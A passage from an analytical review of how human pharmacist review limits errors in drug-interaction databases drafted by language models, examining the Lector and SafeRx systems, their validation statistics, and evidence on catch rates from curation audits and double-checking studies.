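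The word "only" is also too strong. Mistral 7B had been trained on a great deal of text before Pharmdata used it, and no rule inside Lector can undo that. The section summaries are another exception in practice, because a model writes them and they influence the next draft without a recorded human decision. Neves and colleagues do not explain how the learning works, such as whether they retrain the model or put accepted packs in its prompt. So far there are only 37 accepted packs to learn from.

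### Reopening entries when the label changes

An entry can be correct when a reviewer accepts it and become wrong later. The older Novalgina insert lists two drugs, ciclosporin and bupropion, whose blood levels dipyrone can lower. The January 2025 leaflet adds efavirenz, methadone, tacrolimus, sertraline and valproate. A list of interactions drawn from the older text would now lack those five drugs, even if the model had copied it perfectly.

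Not every change matters to every entry. The history at the end of the January 2025 leaflet lists 20 dated submissions for the ordinary tablets between May 2013 and December 2024. The July 2022 submission affected contraindications, warnings and side effects, while the December 2024 submission affected only the legal information. Reopening every entry after each submission would waste a lot of the reviewers' time.

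A sensible procedure would compare the new version of the label with the old one section by section and send packs that depend on altered passages back to a reviewer. Silence packs would need a broader check, because a new sentence anywhere in the label could make them false. The system would also have to look for new statements that no existing pack covers. Existing warnings should probably stay visible during the review, with a note that the label has changed, because they may still be valid.

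PATOS already stores most of what this procedure requires, because each pack records the source version and section it came from. However, Neves and colleagues do not describe a step for reopening packs. A pack can be a draft, under review, accepted or rejected, and there is no status for one whose source has changed.

Their example may contain an outdated record. The label files for Novalgina carry one registration number, but the product catalogue lists another, with Sanofi Medley as the manufacturer. The leaflet's history shows that Anvisa approved a transfer of the registration in November 2023, after a company split, and the holder is now Opella. Both registrations could be valid, but it could also be that nobody updated the catalogue after the transfer.

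Boyce's knowledge base is a useful precedent because it uses a truth maintenance system, a program that stores each conclusion with the reasons for it. Suppose the knowledge base states that drug A blocks an enzyme and that this enzyme clears most of drug B from the body. The system concludes that A will interact with B. If the curators stop accepting the evidence for the first statement, the system withdraws the conclusion and anything else that depended on that statement.

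Curators can also record the assumptions behind their use of a study, and they did so for 58 pieces of evidence. If an assumption turns out to be false, the system automatically alerts the maintainers, who decide whether the study still supports the statement.

Label-based systems need the same kind of record whenever an entry combines several documents. The January 2025 leaflet warns that dipyrone speeds up two enzymes that break down other drugs. If a model used this warning to add a drug that the leaflet does not name, the new entry would depend on both the leaflet and the document showing how the body breaks down the other drug. The system should record both documents so that a change to either one reopens the entry.

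A withdrawal should also be reversible. In August 2016, Novalgina's manufacturer submitted a label change by mistake, and nine days later it resubmitted the previous year's version. A system that had followed the newest file would have needed to restore its earlier entries, which is fairly easy if the old files and decisions have been kept.

### Does the gate guarantee reliability?

Neves and colleagues call the restriction on learning "the mechanism that guarantees the system's institutional reliability". The paper's evidence does not support such a strong claim. They report that reviewers accepted 37 of the 38 curated packs for five medicines and rejected one, but they do not report how many of the 37 were correct.

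An acceptance rate of 97% could mean that the drafts were good or that the reviewers were lenient. The following invented numbers show how two very different reviews could produce the same result, assuming that nobody rejected a correct pack:

| | Good drafts, careful review | Worse drafts, lenient review |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong packs among the 38 | 1 | 8 |
| Wrong packs rejected | 1 | 1 |
| Catch rate | 100% | 12.5% |
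| Wrong packs among the 37 accepted | 0 | 7 |
| Residual error rate | 0% | 19% |

The residual error rate, the share of accepted entries that are wrong, is the figure that matters most to patients. The reported counts are compatible with both columns. A more favourable explanation for the single rejection is that reviewers may have returned many packs and accepted them only after corrections. The paper doesn't give the number of returns or the reason for the rejection.

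Boyce's curators seem to have been more demanding, though they had a different task. They judged whether published studies and other sources supported statements about drugs, and they rejected 74 of the collection's 257 pieces of evidence for at least one statement. A draft taken straight from a label should be easier to accept than a disputed study, so the difference does not prove that Pharmdata's reviewers were too lenient.

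Even if an independent pharmacist checked all 37 accepted packs and found no errors, the sample is so small that the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 8%. That calculation also assumes that the packs are typical of later ones, and they probably aren't. Pharmdata chose the five medicines (dipyrone, ceftriaxone, clonazepam, warfarin and adalimumab) partly because they are well documented. Neves and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to test generics with few documents, newly approved drugs and drugs whose regulatory status is disputed.

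They acknowledge most of these limits. They call their work a position paper, claim no empirical validation, and state that nobody has yet shown the three parts working together in normal use. They warn that curation is expensive and could limit growth. They also recognise that professionals could accept an Evidence Pack uncritically because it looks authoritative. They suggest remedies, such as showing uncertainty and making users acknowledge an entry's limits, but have not tested them.

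Their proposed evaluation would not test whether the assertions are correct, which is the most important question. Its five criteria are whether users can trace every assertion to its source, whether they can reconstruct how the system arrived at it, what share of relevant assertions a person has reviewed, whether the presentation suits the user's role, and whether responsibilities are clear. A wrong entry with complete records could satisfy all five. The researchers regard the dipyrone example as preliminary evidence that the system meets four of the criteria, and the 38 packs as partial evidence for the share reviewed.

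The case for this kind of gate is therefore stronger on accountability than on accuracy. The problems with G6PD deficiency and warfarin came to light because the packs name their sources, so readers can check the packs against the labels. An outside pharmacist could do the same for all 37 accepted packs and produce a first estimate of the residual error rate. The labels are public, but Pharmdata keeps the packs and the reviewers' decisions private.

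## A large system with partial review: SafeRx

SafeRx is a free drug-safety website built at the University of Oradea in Romania, and it is far larger than Lector's collection of 38 packs. Radu, Radu and colleagues (2026) report in *SafeRx* that it contains 9,932 pairs of interacting substances. The pairs come from Romanian labels, a Danish interaction database and specialised sources, such as American boxed warnings and data on which injectable drugs can be mixed. New records wait in a queue, called a curation gate, for a pharmacist's decision. It is unclear how many of the pairs a pharmacist has approved.

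### From a Romanian label to the review queue

Flurbiprofen belongs to the non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs), the family of painkillers that includes ibuprofen. One SafeRx record covers the risk of combining it with other NSAIDs. A record from a Romanian label goes through these steps:

1. The software downloads the label from the Romanian medicines regulator and converts the PDF to text. It discards files that lack the expected markers of a label.
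2. It keeps four sections of the label: 4.3 (contraindications), 4.5 (interactions), 4.6 (pregnancy and breastfeeding) and 4.8 (side effects).
3. GPT-5 extracts the interacting substances, the effect, the mechanism and the recommended action. The prompt tells it to preserve the label's wording and to enter a fixed marker where the label gives no information.
4. The software rejects any response that is not valid JSON, a standard text format for structured data. Some fields allow only terms from a fixed list, and the software changes any other term to a permitted one or to a blank.
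5. It matches the drug names to SafeRx's list of 2,190 substances.
6. A separate GPT-5 prompt reads the extracted description and assigns a severity tier. Tier 1 stops the prescriber, Tier 2 requires an acknowledgement, and Tier 3 shows information without interrupting.
7. The record enters the queue, where a pharmacist can approve, reject or modify it. An append-only log, which accepts new lines but no changes to old ones, stores the reviewer's identity, the decision and copies of the record before and after.

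The copies in the log are a useful addition to the kind of record Lector keeps. They show exactly what the pharmacist changed, so an auditor could use them to find the model's most common mistakes.

SafeRx also has a process for changed labels, which Neves and colleagues do not describe for Lector. It computes a checksum of the four selected sections, extracts them again if the checksum changes, and sends updated records back to the queue. This avoids extra work when only the legal information at the end of a label changes, but it also means that SafeRx misses new warnings in sections it does not read.

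### What the automatic checks can detect

Several of these steps filter out errors before a pharmacist sees the record:

| Check | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Label markers | A file that is not a label | Text garbled in the conversion from PDF |
| Valid JSON | Broken or incomplete output | A wrong fact in the right format |
| Permitted terms | A term that is not on the list | The wrong term from the list |
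| Drug identifiers | Two names for the same substance | A drug that the label does not mention |
| Comparison between sources | Different severity ratings for one pair | Any error in a pair with a single source |

The format checks are probably the least informative about whether a record is correct. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on filling in structured forms from general texts, mostly from Wikipedia. GPT-5 produced output in the required format 98.8% of the time, but only 79.5% of its values exactly matched the correct answer. The scoring was strict, so "United States" counted as wrong where the answer was "American", and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. Its error rate on drug labels could be quite different. But some of the mistakes were the kind that would matter in a dosing rule. One model changed an age range from "15 to 35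 years" to "25 to 35", which no format check could have detected.

Radu and colleagues list as a limitation that SafeRx checks the format after the model has answered, instead of having the model's provider enforce it. Provider enforcement would prevent some broken responses but probably few wrong facts. When Singh and colleagues had providers enforce the format on meeting transcripts, the share of correct values changed by −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points in the three models tested. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026), which tested models that place orders, found a similarly small effect. The largest of its four models got 83.0% of orders right when the format was requested in the prompt and 81.3% when the system enforced it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

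A more useful addition would be a check that each extracted value appears in the label. *Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents* (2025) describes a system for documents such as invoices that checks the format, then whether each extracted value appears in the original text, and then whether the amounts add up. Radu and colleagues acknowledge that SafeRx has no check like the second one, and they did not measure how many extracted values appear in the labels.

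Such a check would catch a drug that the model invented, and it should be fairly easy to add because GPT-5 already has instructions to keep the label's wording. But a simple text search would have missed Llama's change of OxyNorm's iron oxide to iron, because the word "iron" was in the leaflet. The check also would not work for severity or other fields where the model picks a term from a list.

### How interactions can go missing

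SafeRx has no check for omissions, and some of its steps can cause them. The first is the choice of sections. Section 4.5 is the right place to look for interactions, since EMA's *Section 4.5*, a training presentation from the European Medicines Agency, describes it as the section for clinically relevant ones. But SafeRx skips section 4.4, which contains special warnings and precautions. According to EMA's *Summary of product characteristics*, another training presentation, information on a risk also appears in 4.4 when the risk calls for a precaution or a warning to health professionals. SafeRx may therefore record that a drug can cause a side effect but miss the advice on how to prevent it. Rayeed and colleagues found the same problem in American labels, where most contraindications were outside the contraindications section.

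SafeRx also prioritises the label with the most complete information on interactions when several products contain the same substance. This avoids a lot of duplication, but a warning that appears only on another manufacturer's label may never reach the database.

Rejected output is another possible cause. If GPT-5 returns broken JSON, SafeRx saves nothing and does not retry automatically. Unless someone notices and reruns the extraction, every interaction on that label could be missing. Radu and colleagues do not report how often this happened. Rejecting broken output is still better than storing it, but a pharmacist reviewing the queue cannot tell that a record is missing.

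Drug matching can hide interactions that SafeRx contains. The system first looks for shared chemical identifiers and compares names only if that fails. If a name and an identifier point to different substances, it uses the identifier, and it sends ambiguous cases to a pharmacist. This cautious design should prevent many false matches. However, SafeRx keeps a drug and its salts as separate substances because they can behave differently when mixed in an infusion. An interaction recorded for one form is not automatically copied to the other, even when it applies to both.

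Comparing sources could reveal some of these gaps and mistakes, but only 150 of the 9,932 pairs (1.5%) have more than one source. When sources disagree about severity, SafeRx shows the strictest rating, which helps avoid underestimating a risk but may exaggerate it.

### Who decides which interactions are most dangerous

Radu and colleagues state that the language model did not determine "the most safety-critical tier classifications". Their own figures for the Romanian labels contradict this:

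| Source of the severity tier | Records |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5,368 |
| Copied from an equivalent pair | 454 |
| Fixed safety rules | 315 |
| Not explained | 20 |
| Total | 6,157 |

GPT-5 must have directly assigned at least 104 of the 893 Tier 1 ratings in this layer. Rules assigned 315 tiers, another 454 were copied, and the source of 20 more is unexplained. Even if all 789 of these were Tier 1, 104 Tier 1 ratings would remain. The researchers also drew 30 Tier 1 records for their validation from those the model had classified.

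The statement may be closer to the truth for the whole database. Rules set 2,431 of the 6,430 tiers in the Danish layer, and a separate rule flagged 2,411 of the 9,932 final pairs as "never-events", combinations that doctors should generally avoid. But a never-event flag is not a tier, and Radu and colleagues do not report how many of the final Tier 1 ratings came from the model.

A fixed rule isn't necessarily more accurate than a model either. SafeRx has 237 interaction records for the epilepsy drug phenytoin, and 219 of them are Tier 1. Phenytoin has a US boxed warning about heart problems when staff inject it too quickly. That risk is serious, but it exists whether or not the patient takes a second drug. A rule that moves every pair containing phenytoin to Tier 1 because of this warning would explain the high number. Radu and colleagues don't give the reason, but they name the boxed-warning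 data as the main candidate for downgrading.

In the final database, 4,630 pairs, or 47%, are Tier 1. The researchers attribute this mainly to the specialised sources and defend it as a deliberate choice to avoid hiding real dangers. They also recognise that it could add to alert fatigue, but have not tested this. Clinicians could easily learn to ignore the strongest warning if almost half of the pairs carry it. Pharmacists can downgrade these pairs in the review queue, but only the ones they get to.

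### Eighteen wrong names in 200

Three of the researchers, all specialists in clinical pharmacy, carried out two validations. In the first, they independently reviewed a random sample of 200 substances from the list of 2,190. All three identified the same 18 names as wrong, including "azelaztine" for azelastine, "metadone" for methadone and "warfaryn sodium" for warfarin sodium.

Radu and colleagues report this as 91% accuracy in identifying substances, but it mainly tests naming. A record called "metadone" may still have methadone's chemical identifiers, which would let the software match it correctly. Spelling matters more for the 174 substances that have no identifier mapping. If one of them appears under two spellings, SafeRx could store its interactions in two places, and a search for the correct name might miss some of those interactions.

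The three researchers corrected the 18 names. If the other 1,990 names contain mistakes at the same rate, about 180 of them still need correcting, and the paper does not mention a wider search. Fixing this would take little work, since software could compare the whole list with standard drug names and give a pharmacist only the mismatches.

The same reviewers judged the substances' annotations and severity tiers to be "clinically plausible and consistent with source documentation". This is the closest the study comes to checking the records against their sources, but Radu and colleagues give no figures, such as how many annotations the reviewers compared with a label or how many they found wrong.

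### A blinded test of 90 severity tiers

For the second validation, the researchers randomly selected 90 interactions that GPT-5 had classified, 30 from each tier. The same three specialists assigned a tier to each without seeing the model's choice or each other's. The majority agreed with the model in 89 of 90 cases. The exception was flurbiprofen with other NSAIDs, which the model had put in Tier 2 and the majority put in Tier 1.

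This is a strong result for the task the researchers tested. The agreement is much closer than among the commercial databases that Shareef and colleagues compared. However, the model and the three reviewers used the same short description and three tiers, while commercial editors work with different evidence and scales.

Each of the three reviewers disagreed with the model three times. Two of these nine disagreements concerned flurbiprofen. In each of the other seven, only one reviewer disagreed and the other two agreed with the model. A pharmacist reviewing alone might therefore have changed several tiers that most pharmacists would have left unchanged.

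The reviewers had helped to develop SafeRx, which limits the test in two important ways. They presumably knew its tier definitions better than an outside pharmacist would. They also weren't independent of the system's assumptions, although blinding kept them from copying the model's answers.

More importantly, they saw only the information that SafeRx had extracted (the two drugs or drug classes, the effect, the recommendation and the mechanism), not the label. Suppose a label contraindicates a combination, but GPT-5 extracts the advice as "use with caution" and then assigns Tier 2 from that extraction. Reviewers who read the same extraction also choose Tier 2, so the test counts the record as correct although the label supports Tier 1.

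The 99% agreement is therefore evidence that GPT-5 can grade a description much as these pharmacists would, but not that the description is accurate or that the model found every interaction on the label. To check those things, pharmacists would have to work from the labels, as the pharmacist in Zhu and colleagues' study did. Radu and colleagues plan to test extraction accuracy against answers that experts have agreed on, but have not yet done so.

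### What one error in 90 can show

One error in 90 is a rate of 1.1%. Radu and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 96.7% to 100% for agreement, which means an error rate of at most 3.3%. That upper limit is probably too low. Two common methods give this interval for one error in 90: the normal approximation, which treats the result as if it followed a bell curve, and the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the observed results. In the simulations in *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), both methods understated the uncertainty in small samples. With 100 questions, the normal approximation's "95%" intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

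The exact method, known as the Clopper-Pearson interval, avoids this problem. It asks how high the true error rate *p* could be before a result as good as this one became very unlikely. The usual cut-off for the upper end of a 95% interval is a probability of 2.5%:

(1 − *p*)^90 + 90*p*(1 − *p*)^89 = 0.025

The first term is the probability of finding no errors in 90 records, and the second is the probability of finding exactly one. The solution is about 0.060, so the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 6%. Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact method somewhat too cautious and prefer the Wilson interval, but here its upper limit is also about 6%.

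The difference between these rates is substantial when applied to the 5,368 tiers that GPT-5 assigned:

| Error rate | Wrong tiers among 5,368 |
|---|---|
| 1.1%, the rate in the sample | About 60 |
| 3.3%, the limit implied by the published interval | About 180 |
| 6.0%, the exact upper limit | About 320 |

"Wrong" here means only that at least two of the three reviewers would have chosen another tier based on the same description. Extraction errors would be additional.

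The calculation also treats the 90 records as a simple random sample, but the researchers took 30 from each tier. Of the tiered records from Romanian labels, 58% are in Tier 3 and only 15% are in Tier 1. If the model's assignments are distributed the same way, weighting the results by tier size lowers the estimated error rate from 1.1% to 0.9%.

The bigger concern is Tier 3, where the reviewers checked only 30 records and found no errors. The exact upper confidence limit for zero errors in 30 is about 12%. If the true rate were that high across all 3,552 Tier 3 records, about 410 would be wrong. An underestimate could do the most harm in this tier, because the software never interrupts the prescriber for these records. Nothing suggests that the rate is near 12%, but a sample of 30 can't rule it out.

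Sampling equally from each tier also makes the model look slightly better at finding the most dangerous interactions. Radu and colleagues report that it identified 30 of the 31 interactions that the majority placed in Tier 1, or 97%. But Tier 2 is almost twice as large as Tier 1 in the Romanian layer, so the one mistake among the 30 records sampled there represents about 57 records. After correcting for this, the model would have found about 94% of Tier 1 interactions. This estimate is very uncertain because it rests on a single mistake.

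The test covered only the Romanian layer. Nobody has validated the tiers in the Danish layer, where about 4,000 assignments did not come from rules. A model also translates the Danish records into English, which could introduce more errors.

A larger test would help a lot. If reviewers checked 900 randomly selected records and found ten errors, the rate would still be 1.1%, but the exact upper limit would fall to about 2%. Giving reviewers the labels as well would make the result much more useful, because the test would also measure extraction errors.

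### How many pairs has a pharmacist approved?

Radu and colleagues do not report how many of the 9,932 pairs a pharmacist has individually approved. They say the review of records within SafeRx is at "an early, pilot stage". The results they present from pharmacists' work cover the 200 names and the tiers of 90 interactions. In neither case did the pharmacists decide whether to admit a complete record, and 90 interactions would be less than 1% of the database.

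It is also unclear whether the website shows only approved records. The researchers write that new records wait for review before they enter the "validated interaction layer", but the figures they give are for a "final consolidated" layer, and they don't explain whether the two are the same. If the website showed only approved records and contained all 9,932 pairs, pharmacists would have had to approve every pair, which is hard to reconcile with a pilot. It seems more likely that many of the pairs on the website have not been individually reviewed.

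SafeRx has review software with a queue, a set of possible decisions and a good log, but the paper does not establish that every record must pass review before publication.

Radu and colleagues call SafeRx "pharmacist-supervised" and, in a table comparing it with products such as Micromedex, describe its workflow as "pharmacist-supervised, auditable." The table covers what each product is designed to do, not how much of its content has been through that process. A reader could still reasonably conclude from the wording that a pharmacist has checked each warning, as Elsevier's editorial policy requires for Clinical Pharmacology.

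The researchers are open about many of the system's limits. They describe the study as exploratory, recommend SafeRx only as support for professional judgement, and acknowledge that nobody has tested it in clinical practice. An unreviewed database can be useful to a pharmacist who checks each entry against the drug's label. The risk is greater if another developer imports all 9,932 pairs into prescribing software and assumes that someone has reviewed them.

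The SafeRx researchers could reduce that risk without reviewing more records. They could publish how many records pharmacists have approved, rejected and modified, since those totals should already be in the system's log. They could also display each pair's review status, such as "approved by a pharmacist" or "awaiting review", and include it in any data they share. Developers could then import only the approved pairs, or show the others as provisional.

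## How much error human review removes

Neither Pharmdata nor the SafeRx researchers have published a catch rate, the share of wrong entries that their reviewers find. Simple arithmetic can still show how much error a given catch rate would remove, and studies of similar work give some idea of which rates are realistic. The participants in those studies were mostly biologists curating gene databases, researchers copying data out of clinical trials, nurses checking doses, and people looking for letters on a screen. None of the studies tested pharmacists who accept or reject a model's drug entries.

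### The residual error rate

Three quantities determine how many accepted entries are wrong:

- *e*, the share of candidate entries that are wrong
- *d*, the catch rate, or the share of wrong candidates that the reviewer stops
- *r*, the false rejection rate, or the share of correct candidates that the reviewer refuses

Wrong entries get through when the reviewer misses them, so they make up *e*(1 − *d*) of all candidates. Correct entries get through unless the reviewer refuses them, so they make up (1 − *e*)(1 − *r*). Dividing the wrong accepted entries by all accepted entries gives the residual error rate:

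*e*(1 − *d*) / [*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *r*)]

Suppose a model drafts 10,000 entries, 5% of them wrong, and a reviewer rejects 80% of the wrong entries and 2% of the correct ones. These figures are assumptions. The reviewer rejects 400 of the 500 wrong entries and accepts the other 100, along with 9,310 of the 9,500 correct entries. The knowledge base then contains 9,410 entries, and about 1.1% of them are wrong.

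The table shows what happens with better drafts:

| Wrong drafts | Review | Wrong entries accepted | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Catches 80% | 100 | 1.1% |
| 1% | Catches 80% | 20 | 0.2% |
| 1% | Catches 50% | 50 | 0.5% |
| 1% | None | 100 | 1.0% |

In this example, the quality of the drafts matters more than the quality of the review. A mediocre reviewer of good drafts leaves half as many errors as a careful reviewer of worse ones. Publishing the good drafts without review would leave about as many errors as carefully reviewing the worse ones. Review is still worthwhile, because careful review would remove 80 of the 100 errors in the better drafts if the catch rate holds up. A publisher needs both its model's error rate and its reviewers' catch rate to know how accurate its database is.

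An error rate of 5% is plausible for a model's drafts, though measured rates vary a lot. Sengupta and colleagues found that 3.4% of the relations in MEDAKA were wrong or only partly correct. In *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction*, 5.2% of the data points that GPT-4o extracted from published studies were completely false, and false answers were more common when the study did not report the data point. The average error rate in *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a case study in health economics, was 13.4%. At that rate, the same reviewer would leave a residual error rate of 3.1%.

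The false rejection rate has little effect on accuracy. When 5% of drafts are wrong, the residual error rate would rise only from 1.1% to 1.2% if the reviewer in the example rejected 10% of the correct entries instead of 2%. The main harm would be that 950 correct facts were missing or needed more work. When drafts are good, most rejections may be mistakes. With 1% of drafts wrong, the same reviewer rejects 80 wrong entries and 198 correct ones. A long list of rejections therefore doesn't prove that the review was careful, just as Pharmdata's single rejection doesn't prove that the drafts were good.

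### Adding a second reader

If a second pharmacist who also catches 80% of errors reads the 9,410 accepted entries, and the two readers' misses are independent, the second will catch 80 of the 100 remaining errors, leaving 20.

It is optimistic to assume that the second reader catches errors independently of the first, because the 100 remaining errors are ones that a pharmacist has already read and found convincing. A colleague with the same training may find them convincing too. If the second reader catches only 40% of them, 60 remain.

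Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search*, developed a method that helps to explain the difference. They showed people the same search displays twice and recorded how often they missed the target the first time (*P*₁), the second time (*P*₂) and both times (*P*₁₂). If misses happen by chance, *P*₁₂ should equal *P*₁ × *P*₂. If people always miss the same targets, *P*₁₂ should equal the smaller of the two miss rates. For results in between, the share of targets that a person cannot find at all is:

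(*P*₁₂ − *P*₁*P*₂) / (1 − *P*₁ − *P*₂ + *P*₁₂)

The same formula can describe two pharmacists who each miss 20% of the 500 wrong entries, including the same 60 (12%). The share of wrong entries that neither can recognise is then (0.12 − 0.04) / (1 − 0.4 + 0.12), or about 11%. That is roughly 56 entries, and both pharmacists miss another four by chance. A third reader with the same blind spots would barely help, since the 56 would remain. If all misses were independent, two readers would leave 20 errors and a third would reduce them to four.

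In Li and colleagues' simplest experiment, 20 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and their misses were almost entirely due to chance. This supports the optimistic assumption that two reviewers miss errors independently, but the task required no specialist knowledge. Two pharmacists may share a gap in their knowledge, or both may skim the same long table in a drug label. A second reader will probably catch more of the errors the first missed by working differently, for instance by reading the label before seeing the draft.

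### Facts missing from the draft

The formula covers only entries that the model wrote. Suppose a set of labels contains 1,000 relevant facts and the model correctly drafts 850 of them, roughly the recall of PharmGraph-Auditor with GPT-4o. A reviewer who refuses 2% of the correct drafts leaves 833, so recall falls from 85% to about 83%, even though review has made the accepted entries more accurate. Recall after review equals recall before review multiplied by (1 − *r*), where *r* is the share of correct drafts that the reviewer refuses. The catch rate doesn't affect recall, so even a perfect reviewer can't recover the 150 missing facts from the drafts alone.

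Corrections are a partial exception. If the model drafts the wrong dose limit and the reviewer fixes it, the database gains a fact it would otherwise lack, but the reviewer has nothing to correct if the model leaves the dose limit out.

The best evidence comes from systematic reviews, which combine the results of many clinical studies. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared two methods of data extraction in six reviews then under way. In one, versions of Claude extracted the data and a person verified them, and in the other, people did all the work. The comparison covered 9,341 data items from 63 studies.

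| Method | Extracted items that were wrong | Items missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, verified by a person | 0.8% | 10.6% |
| People only | 1.1% | 13.5% |

After human review, fewer than one in a hundred extracted items was wrong, but more than one in ten of the items that should have been extracted were missing. People who worked without Claude did slightly worse on both measures, so omissions are not unique to language models. These versions of Claude are old, and a current model might miss fewer items.

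In *Does level of experience matter when abstracting data for systematic reviews?*, E, Saldanha and colleagues report that omissions (45%) far outnumbered incorrect entries (5%) in the data on trial outcomes. Omissions are probably harder to notice at a curation gate than they were in this study, because systematic reviewers usually work with a form, where a missing item can leave a visible blank. The SafeRx queue has no such blanks.

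Reviewers can raise recall if they go back to the sources. In BioCyc, a collection of databases about microbes, software assigns the initial protein descriptions, and curators then read the published experiments for selected organisms. Caspi, Wilson-Mortier and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of the impact of manual curation in BioCyc*, examined ten bacterial databases and found that curators had changed the names of 6,753 of 26,126 proteins. Many changes only applied the house style, but about 13% of the proteins in each genome received a substantive change. Some of these had been labelled "hypothetical protein", and the curators supplied a function that the software had left out. They could do this because they worked from the literature and because even a protein with no known function has its own page.

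A drug database could have a second person extract facts from the label without seeing the model's draft. If that person also found 85% of the facts, and their misses were unrelated to the model's, both would miss about 22 of the 1,000. *Is systems pharmacology ready to impact upon therapy development?* recommends a similar process for pharmacology databases, with two curators entering each result separately and the team reviewing any disagreement. The gain would be smaller if the person and the model tended to miss facts in the same difficult parts of the label.

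### How many errors expert curators leave

Human review should ideally leave no more errors than experts make when they write entries themselves. Researchers have audited biology databases whose editors work much as Elsevier's pharmacists do.

Biologists with doctorates enter facts from research papers, such as which cofactor an enzyme requires, into EcoCyc, which covers the bacterium *E. coli*, and the *Candida* Genome Database, which covers a group of yeasts. In *Curation accuracy of model organism databases*, Keseler, Skrzypek and colleagues (2014) had eight people from outside the respective database teams compare 633 of these facts with the cited papers. They found 10 factual errors, a rate of 1.6%. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate was 0.3% to 2.8% in EcoCyc and 0.4% to 3.6% in the *Candida* database.

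Curators seem to have attached a few statements to the wrong gene or protein. In one case, a curator relied on a confusing summary in the text and missed a figure that showed the actual results.

The real error rate may be somewhat higher than 1.6%. Keseler and colleagues re-examined only the facts that the checkers had flagged, so the count leaves out any errors the checkers missed. If the checkers caught 80% of the errors, the true rate would be about 2%. The count also leaves out four facts that were true but cited the wrong paper or an incomplete list of papers. The researchers excluded these because they would not lead a scientist to a false conclusion. In a drug knowledge base that is supposed to show where each fact came from, a wrong citation is itself a defect, and counting these four would raise the rate from 1.6% to 2.2%.

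The audit also measured false rejections, which is rarely done. The checkers initially reported 21 errors, but only 10 were real errors. Apart from the four citation problems, most of the others were facts that the checkers had wrongly marked as unsupported. These false rejections were about 1% of the correct facts, so the 2% assumed in the example above is reasonable.

Other audits found more errors. Salwinski and colleagues, cited by Keseler and colleagues, found that 3.8% of 574 protein interactions were wrong, with rates of 3% to 9% in individual databases. In *Comprehensive curation and analysis of global interaction networks in Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, curators rechecked 4,111 of their own entries on yeast interactions and found errors in about 4%. They also compared their collection with three other databases that had covered the same papers. Their own collection had missed 5% to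 20% of the interactions and the others 36% to 50%, so omissions were again more common than false entries.

These rates should apply fairly well to pharmacists who write entries from labels, though labels have a more regular structure than research papers and may be easier to read accurately. They are less informative about pharmacists who review drafts, because a reviewer can accept a draft without opening the label, whereas the biologists had to read the paper to write anything.

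Publishers can't rely on users to report the remaining errors. EcoCyc received about one error report every two months, and the *Candida* database one or two a year, even though both had a link for reporting errors. Few complaints about a drug database are therefore weak evidence that it has few errors.

### Checking another person's extraction

Systematic reviewers have tested whether a second person should verify a completed data extraction form or extract the data again from scratch. Verification resembles human review of a language model's output before it enters a knowledge base, except that a person wrote the draft.

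Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper (2017), in *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*, found only one study that compared having one person extract data and another verify them with having two people extract data independently and then settle their differences. That study, a 2006 trial by Buscemi and colleagues, used data from 30 clinical trials and found error rates of 17.7% with verification and 14.5% with independent extraction. The difference was statistically significant but had little effect on the combined results of the reviews.

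A larger trial found an even smaller gap. In *A randomized trial provided new evidence on the accuracy and efficiency* (2019), 26 pairs of people each extracted data from six articles. The error rate was 16% with ordinary verification and 15% with independent extraction. In an earlier report on the same trial, *Data Abstraction Assistant, a new tool, saves time without compromising the accuracy*, Saldanha, Smith and colleagues wrote that the forms had a median of 121 items and that omissions counted as errors. Counting omissions helps explain why these rates are much higher than those in the biology audits, which did not count them.

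The 2019 trial also tested software that links each extracted item to its location in the article, much as PharmGraph-Auditor links facts to the label. The error rate with these links was 17%, no better than without them. A link makes an item easier to check, but the verifier still has to follow the link and understand the passage.

Both trials measured errors only after checking, so they cannot show what share of the errors the checker caught. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured errors before and after checking in *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis*. They recruited 100 postgraduate students in China to extract four numbers from each of 20 clinical trials. The students formed 43 pairs, compared their answers and discussed the differences until they agreed. The trial's preprint, by Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2023), reports that the share of wrong numbers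 fell from 35% to 22%, so the pairs removed a little over a third of the errors.

Working in pairs reduced the students' error rate only from 35% to 22%. If their mistakes had been independent, both partners would have been wrong on about 12% of the numbers (0.35 × 0.35), so pairs that settled every disagreement correctly would have had an error rate of about 12% or less. The higher rate means that partners often made mistakes on the same numbers or chose the wrong answer when they disagreed. Either problem would also limit the value of a second pharmacist.

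Comparing answers did not reduce one kind of mistake, in which students copied a number correctly but assigned it to the wrong treatment group. This affected 10% of the trials before the comparison and 13% afterwards, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers suggest that the pairs concentrated on whether the numbers were right and neglected which group they belonged to. The equivalent in a drug database would be a genuine warning attached to the wrong drug, which a reviewer who checks only the wording of the warning could miss.

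Pharmacists would almost certainly do better than these students, many of whom were new to the task and were reading in a foreign language. It is less clear whether more experience would help trained extractors. Students with experience made errors on 53% of the trials, and the others on 68%. E and colleagues found error rates of 19% for more experienced extractors and 21% for less experienced ones. Mathes and colleagues summarise a study by Horton and colleagues that found error rates between 24% and 26% at every level of extraction experience.

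### Double-checking medicines

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. The task differs from reviewing text, but it shows how a checking rule works in practice.

*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) reports observations of 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to patients in a children's hospital. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of those doses. Nurses carried one out more than 90% of the time, but only 36 of the checks (1%) were independent. Nearly all the others were "primed", meaning one nurse shared information that could influence the other's judgement. Among doses that required a double-check, the error rate was not significantly lower for those that received one (odds ratio 0.89, confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21).

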